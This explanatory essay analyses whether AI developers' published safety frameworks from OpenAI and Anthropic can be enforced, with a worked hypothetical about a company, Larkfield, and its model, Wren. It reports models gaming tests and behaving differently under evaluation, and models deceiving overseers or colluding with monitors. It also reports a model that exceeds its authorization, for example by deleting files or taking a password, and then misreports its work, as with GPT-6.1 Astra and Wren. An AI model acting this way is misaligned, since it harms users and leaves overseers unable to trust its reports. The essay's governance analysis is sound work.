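# Can AI developers be held to their safety frameworks when unpublished criteria decide a release?

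## Safety frameworks, release decisions and what enforceability requires

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tests its models for, what level of dangerous ability would call for action, and which safeguards it would then put in place. Developers write these frameworks for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. The report adds that most efforts of this kind remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of the practices into law.

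Frameworks matter most when a company decides whether to release a model. A release criterion is a condition that a model must meet before its developer offers it to users. Some release criteria are published in the developer's framework, but a developer may also release a finished model or hold it back on grounds that appear in no framework, and the public may learn of those grounds later or never. These unpublished criteria make it hard to judge what the published ones are worth as promises. Whether anyone can hold a developer to either kind depends on how release decisions are made and on what it takes to enforce a promise.

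METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, first proposed safety frameworks in 2023, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties. METR called them Responsible Scaling Policies, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, still uses that name for its own. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which allowed the company to deploy only models whose risk after safeguards it rated "medium" or lower. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers committed to publishing such frameworks.

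Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by the time SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI developers manage risk, studied them. Its study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), describes the core of a good framework as an "if-then" rule. If a model reaches a stated level of danger, the company must reach a stated level of protection, and if it cannot, it should pause development or release until it can. The rule is written down beforehand because AI abilities can arrive suddenly and some possible harms are irreversible, so developers cannot count on learning from accidents as older industries did.

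Legislators have since also made frameworks a way for outsiders to check on companies. Stelling and colleagues doubt that the documents suit this purpose. They scored the twelve against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power; the best scored 34% and the median was 18%. They concede that the criteria are demanding for a young field, and the scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. Their main complaint, which does not depend on the scores, is that many of the commitments are so vague that a reader cannot tell afterwards whether the company kept them.

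### From training to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes in some detail the steps between training a model and releasing it. To illustrate these steps, suppose a company called Larkfield works much as OpenAI does and has trained a model called Wren.

Larkfield begins by measuring what Wren can do in the areas its framework covers. OpenAI tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. Its framework covers only severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Many of the tests run automatically. For cybersecurity, Larkfield might instruct Wren to break into forty simulated computer networks. To find the most that an attacker could get out of the model, the testers use a version that hardly ever refuses a request and give it the best tools available.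 OpenAI still treats a single round of results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

Larkfield then compares the results with its capability thresholds, the described levels of ability that trigger safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two such thresholds: High, where a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, where it could open unprecedented ones. If Larkfield treats thirty successful break-ins out of forty as its sign of High capability, Wren's thirty-three would exceed that mark. At OpenAI, a score like that would not by itself decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. Staff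 would put the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own safety leaders, which weighs all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a closer study, for example by outside experts or in a laboratory.

A model at the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical threshold also needs them during development. (OpenAI first placed a model at Critical in September 2026, as it announced in *Path to Astra*.) Larkfield's safeguards could include training Wren to refuse dangerous requests, watching for suspicious use, or selling only to customers whose identity it has checked. At OpenAI, a second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they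 work, and how much risk remains.

The Safety Advisory Group also reads this report. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence on the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose changes. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The executives also appoint the group's members and can decide without the group. The board of directors can reverse a decision. OpenAI (2025) told the governments preparing the Paris summit on AI that the board's Safety and Security Committee, announced in May 2024, oversees major releases.

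A system card, which reports the model's test results and safeguards, accompanies the release. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each tracked area and its reasons for going ahead, though it may redact or summarise them to protect safety or its intellectual property. The promise does not require any public record of a model that the company does not deploy.

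Release can also happen in stages. In November 2026, OpenAI let only a small group of vetted customers use a model that it rated Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections at each stage. In internal deployment, the developer uses the model inside the company, so Wren might write Larkfield's software for months before any customer can use Wren, or after the executives have decided not to release it. The procedure may change too. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

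### Binding, enforceable and accountable

People arguing about frameworks often use three words interchangeably. It helps to keep them apart, because a person can be answerable for a decision that no rule governs, and a rule can impose a duty that nobody can enforce.

A commitment is binding when its author has a duty to keep it and cannot simply set it aside. A legislature could order every developer to follow its own framework without naming an agency to bring cases or setting a penalty for failure. Larkfield would then have a legal duty but would face only criticism if it ignored that duty.

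A commitment is enforceable when someone other than the party that made it can establish a breach and impose a consequence. Suppose Larkfield signs a contract promising a hospital thirty days' notice before any change to Wren, and a fixed payment each time it fails to do so. If Larkfield gives no notice, the hospital can show a court the date of the change and collect the payment.

Accountability applies to a decision-maker rather than to a commitment. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) adopts Mark Bovens's account of accountability, which has three conditions: others can observe what the decision-maker does (information), a competent body can demand a justification (debate), and that body can impose consequences if the conduct was unsatisfactory (judgment). If Larkfield's chief executive cancels Wren's launch over a worry that the framework doesn't mention, she has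 not breached it. She is still accountable for the decision if the board can see the evidence she saw, call her in to defend the decision, and dismiss her if the defence fails.

Nobody outside Larkfield can enforce a criterion that no outsider has read, because enforcement requires comparing what the company did with a rule. Accountability requires a person to answer for the decision and a forum to question them, so a board or a regulator with the right powers could still make the executives explain why they used the criterion. Such forums are scarce in practice. Rost compares six arrangements for governing AI and considers the voluntary commitments of frontier developers the weakest in institutional design, though he says his assessments are one analyst's judgment.

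### Five conditions for enforcing a commitment

Enforcing a commitment requires a criterion definite enough to breach, a party entitled to complain, access to evidence, a body that can decide, and a remedy. The hospital in the example has all five because the contract and the courts supply them. A company that publishes a safety framework supplies at most some of them.

To be enforceable, a rule must be definite enough for people to tell whether it has been broken. Suppose Larkfield's framework bars the release of any model that breaks into at least 30 of the 40 test networks until its filters stop at least 95 of 100 trial attacks. If Larkfield releases Wren with filters that stop 90, even a non-expert can see that it has broken the rule. Real frameworks are seldom this precise. OpenAI's test for a model with High capability is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI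 rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the company generally doesn't specify how much assurance safeguards must provide, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". In the study by Stelling and colleagues, all twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and words such as "severe" and "acceptable" often had no measurable condition attached. Narrower wording can also be open to dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and its critics disagreed over whether the phrase "in conjunction with" limited the cases in which one of its safeguards applied.

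Vague criteria in a safety framework leave outsiders unable to show that a company broke its word, but there are reasonable arguments for them. Tests become outdated quickly, and a company that must meet a numerical threshold has a reason to build filters that stop the attacks in the test and little else. Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may be sensible while the science is unsettled.

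Someone must also have the right to complain. Each party to a contract can hold the other to it, but Larkfield addresses its framework to the public, and no other party signs it. OpenAI lets any employee raise a concern about a possible violation of its framework and commits to investigating, but the company itself handles these complaints. OpenAI's framework provides no similar channel for customers, victims of cyberattacks, or competitors that gave something up to keep their own promises.

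Enforcement also requires evidence, and the developer controls access to it. A competitor may suspect that Wren's filters stop 90 attacks rather than 95, but Larkfield holds the test logs and chose which figures to publish in the system card. At OpenAI, employees may request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material. The company brings in outside evaluators when it judges that a release warrants deeper testing and when such testing is "available and feasible". These provisions are useful, but the company that might have broken the rule still decides who can examine the evidence. Even an investigator with every log would face the problem of models that behave differently under test.

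Even if the evidence comes out, Larkfield might read its rule differently from everyone else, for example by arguing that ten of the trial attacks were unrealistic and should not count. Only a body that can give a final answer can end such a dispute, and the answer carries little weight if it comes from Larkfield. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group settles doubts about whether the framework applies to a model, executives make the final decision on release, and the board can overturn that decision. Of the three, the board is furthest from the people who want to ship the product, but it is still part of the company. Stelling and colleagues found that many other frameworks do not make clear who has the final decision or a veto.

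Finally, enforcement requires a remedy for the breach. A court or an agency might fine the company, award damages or order it to withdraw the model. Some laws now penalize developers for violating their own frameworks. In California, a large developer risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. If Larkfield has let the public download Wren's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, no fine will bring the copies back. Only an order before release could prevent that harm, and the court or agency would have to know about the planned release in time to issue one.

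A published framework can therefore set a definite criterion and still fail the other four requirements. Larkfield's rule about 95 attacks is definite. But if the company ships Wren at 90 and writes in the system card only that the filters "met internal standards", an outsider who correctly guesses this has no right to complain, no access to the logs, no tribunal to hear the case and no penalty to ask for. The only remaining pressure is the risk to Larkfield's reputation. Such pressure can be effective. Stelling and colleagues cite research in which developers often responded to public assessments, particularly where their ability to hire or their relations with regulators were at stake. But it works only when the breach becomes known, and Larkfield decides for itself how much damage to its reputation it will accept.

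### When published and unpublished criteria disagree

Suppose Larkfield also has an unpublished criterion. Its executives keep an internal scorecard that the framework does not mention, and a model needs 80 points out of 100. Wren earns points for how reliably it stays within its instructions on long jobs, how trial customers rate it, and how its safeguards compare with those of rival products. Wren can then be in any of four positions.

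| Wren's position | Attacks stopped (published rule: 95) | Scorecard (unpublished rule: 80) | Larkfield's decision | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes both | 97 | 86 | Release | A release that fits the framework |
| Fails both | 90 | 62 | No release | No product |
| Passes only the published criterion | 97 | 62 | No release, if the scorecard can block one | No product |
| Passes only the unpublished criterion | 90 | 86 | Release, if the scorecard can override the framework | A release that appears to fit the framework, unless the 90 comes out |

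When the two criteria agree, the scorecard does not change the outcome, and few people would have reason to ask about it. The problem arises in the two cases where they disagree, and the last column shows why it is hard to detect. Outsiders cannot distinguish a model that only the scorecard blocked from one that failed both criteria, or a model that Larkfield released against its own rule from one that passed.

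If Wren passes only the published criterion and Larkfield holds it back, the company has broken no promise. A framework of this type sets conditions that a model must meet before release, but it does not oblige the developer to release every model that meets them. OpenAI's executives are free to say no after a favourable recommendation, and OpenAI did withhold a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in 2026 for reasons to do with its conduct. Most people who worry about AI risk would welcome the extra caution, but they would not know the reason for it. The scorecard may have picked up a danger that the framework does not cover. Other developers and the public would want to know about that danger, but there may be no system card to describe it because the model was never released. Or the low score may have come from unhappy trial customers, and Larkfield may be citing safety to avoid admitting that the product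 was not ready. Larkfield might also drop the scorecard before the next launch, and no one outside the company would notice the lost protection. Enforcement cannot help with any of this, since there is no published rule to enforce. A body that could question the executives would help, because it could find out which of these things had happened.

If Wren passes only the unpublished criterion and Larkfield releases it, the company will have shipped a model in a condition that it told the public it would not ship. Users and bystanders will bear a risk that the framework gave them reason to think they would not face. Enforcement is at least conceivable in this case because the release can be compared with a published rule, but the five conditions determine whether it can happen. An explanation from the executives would be welcome but not enough, because the company would still have broken its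 promise, even if it had a good reason.

This is still only a possible breach, because the framework may allow exceptions. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards when another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must then acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and remain more protective than that developer. OpenAI has thus partly published a criterion that Larkfield keeps in a private scorecard, the comparison with rivals. OpenAI's published framework also lets executives accept remaining risk, without those conditions. If Larkfield's framework gave its executives that power over the rule on filters, they could release Wren at 90 without breaking any rule.

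## What the published frameworks commit developers to, and how freely they can be changed

Published frameworks mix sentences that require the developer to act with sentences that give it powers, such as the power to accept remaining risk. Both kinds sometimes appear in the same paragraph. To find out what the developer has promised, a reader has to work out what, if anything, would violate each sentence.

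Most of the text in the frameworks falls into four categories. A threshold duty requires the company to act once a model reaches a stated level of ability. A procedural duty requires it to carry out a step, such as a test or a report, whatever the result. A stated aim is something the company hopes or expects to do, and a reserved discretion is a choice the company keeps for itself. The table gives an example of each from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025.

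| Kind of clause | Decisive words | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold duty | Systems with High capability "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk" before deployment | Deploying such a system with weaker safeguards, if anyone can show what "sufficiently" requires |
| Procedural duty | "every covered model undergoes the suite of Scalable Evaluations" | Deploying a covered model that skipped the automated tests |
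| Stated aim | "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework" before any model reaches Critical | Nothing, since an expectation can turn out wrong without a broken promise |
| Reserved discretion | Executives make "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks" | Nothing, unless someone without that authority decides |

Procedural duties are the easiest to check, because a company either ran the tests or did not. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accuses OpenAI of neglecting such a duty by not publishing promised assessments of loss-of-control risk. But a procedure protects people only if the company acts on what it finds, and Larkfield could run every test it promised, write up a bad result and still release Wren.

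Duties that apply once a model crosses a threshold offer more protection, but whether they apply depends on several judgments by the company. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model and whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it decides that either condition is not met, the duty doesn't apply, and an outsider has to dispute that decision before complaining about a missing safeguard. The argument over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model was about this kind of decision.

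Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework also combines duty with discretion. When a model reaches one of its capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, the company reviews a safety case before an external launch. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Launching without a review would plainly breach the framework, but a launch after a lenient review would be much harder to challenge, because Google itself decides whether the argument is good enough.

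### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI tracks a risk most closely when it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the model to the harm, the relevant ability must be measurable, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be new, meaning people could not have caused it with the tools available around 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories of risk met these criteria in 2025.

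| Category | High | Critical | What High triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human help | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external deployment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks given only a general goal | The same two, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment |
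| AI self-improvement | Equals a capable mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for example by cutting a generation of progress to a fifth of its 2024 duration for several months | Security controls |

Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. A model could therefore cause harm without any malicious user.

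Two readers can disagree about whether the same model meets these definitions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the biological threshold doesn't specify whether a model must help nearly all novices or only one in ten thousand. The cybersecurity threshold depends on automation, so a model that made human hackers far more effective without replacing them might stay below it.

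At the Critical level, in all three categories, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is the closest thing in the document to a hard rule, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) treats it as a commitment to pause.

OpenAI had to apply the rule in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It confirmed the designation on 1 September. Between those dates, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models intended for deployment. The company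 also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Some training and testing of Astra went ahead under stricter controls, while a significant number of other tasks stayed paused.

Whether that amounted to the promised halt depends on how one reads "until". The duty ends once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, but the clause does not state where it must specify them or who must agree that they are adequate. OpenAI can argue that it specified them in August, when it set new rules for isolating and monitoring Astra. A critic can reply that a company which writes the standard after the model has arrived can write one that its current safeguards already meet. The critic could add that OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached it before the update. OpenAI broke no promise by missing the update, because it had only "expected" to make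 it, but without the update the halt rule had no definite end.

The rule also appears in only one of OpenAI's two frameworks, the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI calls "the foundation" of its approach. OpenAI names the other, the Frontier Governance Framework, as its framework for the purposes of California law. The highest cybersecurity tier in that framework repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word but does not require OpenAI to halt development. It bars deployment if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The Frontier Governance Framework is stricter in another respect, because it counts an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm.

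### Deception and acting beyond authorization

None of the three tracked categories covers whether a model tells the truth or follows its instructions. Suppose Wren breaks into only 12 of Larkfield's 40 test networks, well below the High threshold, but on long programming jobs it deletes files it had no permission to touch and then reports that it left them alone. If Larkfield has copied OpenAI's thresholds, none of them would stop the release.

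OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mentions deception under "Undermining Safeguards", one of its research categories, which are risks that OpenAI studies but does not yet track. The category covers models that deceive their overseers, collude with the systems monitoring them or sabotage safeguards. If OpenAI finds such a tendency in a model that also has High or Critical capability in a tracked category, the case for its safeguards should hold up despite the tendency, which OpenAI lists as a "potential response". Wren, at 12 networks out of 40, would not trigger this response.

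The framework also lists five kinds of argument that OpenAI could use to show that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm. The company might argue that the model:

- cannot act on its own for long enough;
- applies human values and shows little sign of deception;
- reliably follows instructions;
- works under oversight that would catch it;
- has no access to the tools it would need.

OpenAI asks for one or more of these for each route to severe harm. It could therefore approve a model that sometimes deceives people if it had good reason to trust the monitoring. This makes sense for a rule meant to prevent mass casualties, because strong containment can prevent the harm whatever the model's character. It also means that honesty is one way to qualify for release but is never required. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also objects that OpenAI would accept good behaviour in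 tests as evidence of alignment. A model trying to subvert its safeguards could behave well in every test and do harm only rarely once in use.

The Frontier Governance Framework comes closer to covering Wren's fault. Its definition of loss of control includes a model that evades the controls of its developer or user, and its tiers refer to deception and unauthorized action. At the second tier, for example, a model can reliably escape detection across a range of tests. But OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the risks of self-improvement, and they mostly describe what a model can do. Wren's false report about the files shows a tendency, which doesn't require great ability. A far more capable model might lack that tendency even if it could fool every monitor.

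### What the revision of 2025 changed

In February 2025, OpenAI announced in its paper for the Paris summit that it would revise the risk thresholds and safeguards of its 2023 framework later that year. It published the new version on 15 April. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes this version as having "stronger requirements" for minimizing risk.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had removed its "medium" ceiling on releases and would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

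The change was less drastic than this comparison suggests, because the two versions use "high" differently. In 2023 OpenAI rated the risk that remained after safeguards, whereas "High" in 2025 describes what a model can do without them. A model with dangerous abilities could also have passed the old rule if its safeguards brought the rating down to medium. The 2025 version drops that named limit and instead requires OpenAI to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

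OpenAI had good reason to replace its old safeguard test, which would have repeated the capability tests with the safeguards switched on. A model could score well by refusing plain requests, yet still comply when a user disguised them. OpenAI's change log describes the approach as flawed, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which is otherwise highly critical of the company, agrees. The new version is a better test of the safeguards, but it gives OpenAI more discretion in judging them.

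OpenAI has removed some subjects from its tracked list. It took persuasion out of the framework, saying that the risks did not fit the definition of severe harm, and proposed handling them through usage policies and investigations of misuse. Nuclear and radiological risks became a research category, partly because OpenAI could not study weapons development fully without classified information. Manipulation has since returned in the Frontier Governance Framework, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and relies largely on monitoring after release.

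Other changes strengthened the document. It now covers significant AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally if they represent a substantial advance in capability, and it addresses the danger of a misaligned model during internal use. The 2023 version had one sentence on alignment, which the same commentary called "extremely frustrating".

In its 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations. The 2025 version leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's judgment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* contends that the company had ignored the earlier promise, and calls the replacement "weaker but more honest". The change log lists twelve key changes and gives reasons for several, but it omits the loss of the audit promise, so a reader could discover it only by comparing the two texts.

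### When a rival is less careful

The revision also added a clause on what OpenAI may do if another company develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. The three conditions described earlier then apply: overall risk must not meaningfully rise, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI must also share information to show that its safeguards are more protective.

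Suppose a competitor, Tarnbrook, releases a model as good as Wren at breaking into networks, with filters that stop only 60 of 100 trial attacks. Larkfield's rule requires 95. If Larkfield's framework had a clause like OpenAI's, the company could lower its requirement to 80, as long as it announced the change, showed that its filters were still more effective than Tarnbrook's, and concluded that the change would not make the world more dangerous.

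The argument for the clause is that if attackers can already use Tarnbrook's model, strict filters on Wren may do little more than inconvenience honest customers. Some of those customers would switch to Tarnbrook, so Larkfield would lose business without making anyone safer.

This reasoning works best if attackers could use either model almost interchangeably, which may not be the case. Wren might be cheaper or find different flaws, and attackers could switch to a second weakly protected model when Tarnbrook bans them or repairs its filters. Larkfield would also be judging the overall risk when it stood to gain from a low estimate. And if every careful developer had such a clause, the least careful developer would determine how far the others could relax.

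Outsiders could check some of the conditions more easily than others. Anyone can see whether OpenAI has made a public acknowledgement. Comparing safeguards is harder because each developer knows far more about its own than about a rival's, though the promise to share information would help. OpenAI itself assesses the overall risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports the clause overall but doubts that OpenAI would stay more protective than its rival. It argues that a company allowed to lower its safeguards has less reason to hide that they are inadequate.

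A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decision less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, one factor is the "baseline risk from other deployments", which includes other companies' models and the public evidence about their safeguards. None of the three conditions applies to that step. OpenAI could judge a safeguard sufficient partly because dangerous models were already on the market, without having to announce any adjustment.

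### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic went further in making its promises depend on competitors. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place for a more dangerous model. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that general pledge. Anthropic would still delay development in some circumstances, but not if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

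In place of the pledge, Anthropic built the policy around two kinds of publication. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out the safety work the company plans to do, and Risk Reports give its assessment of how dangerous its models are and how well its protections work. The policy also separates what Anthropic intends to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company might not make anyone safer. If Anthropic stopped while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also argued that the science of testing had not produced thresholds as clear as the original policy assumed.

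The argument about pausing unilaterally has some merit, and Anthropic could not have fully tested it in advance. But the pledge was valuable because it applied even when pausing would hurt the company. A company with a comfortable lead can wait at little risk, so a promise to delay only in that position removes protection where competitive pressure is strongest. The new promise is also harder to enforce, because an outsider must now establish how far ahead Anthropic is as well as whether its safeguards are adequate, and the size of its lead depends partly on rivals' unreleased models.

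The new publications give outsiders something to check in return, since they can see if Anthropic fails to publish a Risk Report or misses a goal in its roadmap. In the terms used for OpenAI's clauses, Anthropic weakened a threshold duty and added procedural duties and stated aims. Outsiders may therefore learn more about its risks, but they have a weaker promise that the company will stop because of them.

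Anthropic's lead condition, like OpenAI's rival clause, makes a company's restraint depend partly on its competitors. Under OpenAI's clause, the company can use weaker safeguards if it confirms that a rival has developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's condition depends on the size of its lead and affects whether it keeps building.

### OpenAI's rewrite

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework again. The company said in *Pacing model development* that it wanted an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It intended to involve outside organisations but gave no date for the revision. Axios reported that most of the existing document dated from 2023. That is true of its basic design and the Critical level, but the 2025 revision changed much of the rest.

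No new version appears to have come out by 18 November 2026, when OpenAI published a post about how it now manages risk. In the meantime, the company has announced new rules in posts like that one. The August post, for example, requires monitoring whenever OpenAI uses tools in training or evaluating models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI "aims" to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. If a critical security boundary has likely been violated, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are otherwise "expected to pause the activity".

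These rules are more precise than most of the framework. OpenAI's 20% figure for the computing power that the monitoring adds is an estimate, and OpenAI would break no promise if the true figure were 10% or 30%. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* nevertheless calls it the only number to which anyone can hold OpenAI until the new framework arrives. The 30-minute limit on investigating an alarm is a better candidate, but it appears in a blog post that describes the "current implementation", and OpenAI has not committed to any procedure for changing the limit.

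OpenAI's November post adds that models must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal deployment, and again before release to customers. OpenAI has introduced safety cases and asks for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. The post says the company's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 framework, that group reviews every deployment within its scope. The new wording would weaken this commitment if it replaced the old, but not if it only describes extra reviews at earlier stages. OpenAI has not yet published a text that makes clear which it means.

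It is also uncertain who will do the rewriting. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

OpenAI takes deception and unauthorized action more seriously in its posts than in its framework. The August post names deception and unauthorized access among the behaviours that become more dangerous as models improve, and describes training to make models more honest about what they have done. Neither post sets a level of honesty or obedience that a model must reach before release. On 29 October, OpenAI also updated its Model Spec, a separate public description of how its models should behave. The new version gives a central place to honesty and faithfulness to human intent, but OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully meet it, as CNA's *OpenAI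 says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported. Since OpenAI already offers models that fall short of the Model Spec, fully meeting it cannot be a condition of release.

### Can a promise bind a company that may rewrite it?

Suppose Larkfield's framework requires its filters to stop 95 attacks. On Monday the company lowers the figure to 88, and on Tuesday it releases Wren with filters that stop 90. It has kept to its framework on both days. A sceptic would argue that the framework never constrained Larkfield, because the company could remove the rule whenever it got in the way. The hospital in the earlier example is in a better position, since Larkfield cannot shorten the thirty days' notice in the contract without the hospital's agreement.

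The usual reply is that rewriting a rule exposes a developer to scrutiny that it could avoid by quietly ignoring the rule. If the text is dated, anyone can check what the rule was on the day of a release. Larkfield then has to either comply or change its promise in public, perhaps in the week when journalists are paying most attention. If it must also give reasons, its staff and customers can judge them. When Larkfield can change a rule only in this way, it will sometimes improve the filters instead.

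The strength of this reply depends on when the public learns of the change. If Larkfield must announce it two months before it applies, critics can object and customers can prepare. If Larkfield can explain the change afterwards, Wren will already be in use. OpenAI's arrangements are closer to the second case. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and the executives decide. OpenAI commits to reviewing the document at least once a year, but sets no notice period for changes. For the Frontier Governance Framework, it promises to publish material changes and their justifications "within 30 days of the update", so it could release a model before publishing them. California's statute also allows 30 days. OpenAI does take material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework to the board's Safety and Security Committee, so there is some scrutiny before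 the public learns of them.

The record of revisions partly supports the reply. In 2025 OpenAI gave two months' warning that changes were coming, though without details, and it explained why it had removed persuasion from the framework, which gave critics a specific argument to answer. But its change log did not mention the change to the audit promise, which shows the weakness of relying on the company's own account. The change came to light because the old text was already public.

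Forbidding revision would also be unwise. If the 2023 framework had been binding, OpenAI would have had to keep a test of safeguards that both the company and its critic considered unsound. The events of August 2026 also led OpenAI to add protections that no earlier version required. A developer that could never change its framework would have good reason to promise very little. The sceptic's complaint is strongest against changes that loosen a rule for a model already close to release. A company could rule out those changes and still be free to tighten its rules at any time.

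A company can stop keeping a promise without removing it from its framework, and comparing versions of the text will not reveal this. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI did this with the audits and with a promise to test versions of each model specially trained for particular kinds of misuse. Anyone relying on a framework therefore needs evidence of what the company does as well as a history of the wording.

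The voluntary commitments AI companies made to the White House from July 2023 onwards show how little such evidence there can be. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored sixteen companies on eight commitments, using a detailed rubric and only what companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

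A company that scores zero on that measure may still have excellent security for its model weights and have published nothing about it, and some secrecy about defences is reasonable. But the public cannot distinguish that company from one that did nothing, even though both made the same promise and neither has revised it. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

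## Release criteria that no published framework contains

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report from earlier that day that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had begun reaching customers less than four weeks before the announcement. Large developers rarely abandon a model this close to launch over safety. The reasons OpenAI gave concerned how the model behaved while doing tasks, rather than the dangerous abilities that safety frameworks measure.

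### What was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in an interview with the Journal. According to a Greek account of that interview, Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding jobs without human help, but did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment, meaning how far a model does what people want.

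GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse at telling users honestly what it had and had not done. It had also become worse at keeping to the actions it had permission to take, which OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It went ahead with tasks without asking the user first, and it sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

Suppose a shop asks Larkfield's model, Wren, to repair its payment page, and the repair requires a password for the customer database. If Wren takes the password from an employee's private notes and opens the database, it exceeds its authorization. If it then reports that it never opened the database, it also misleads the shop. The two faults are worse together because the shop relies on Wren's report to learn whether Wren stayed within its limits.

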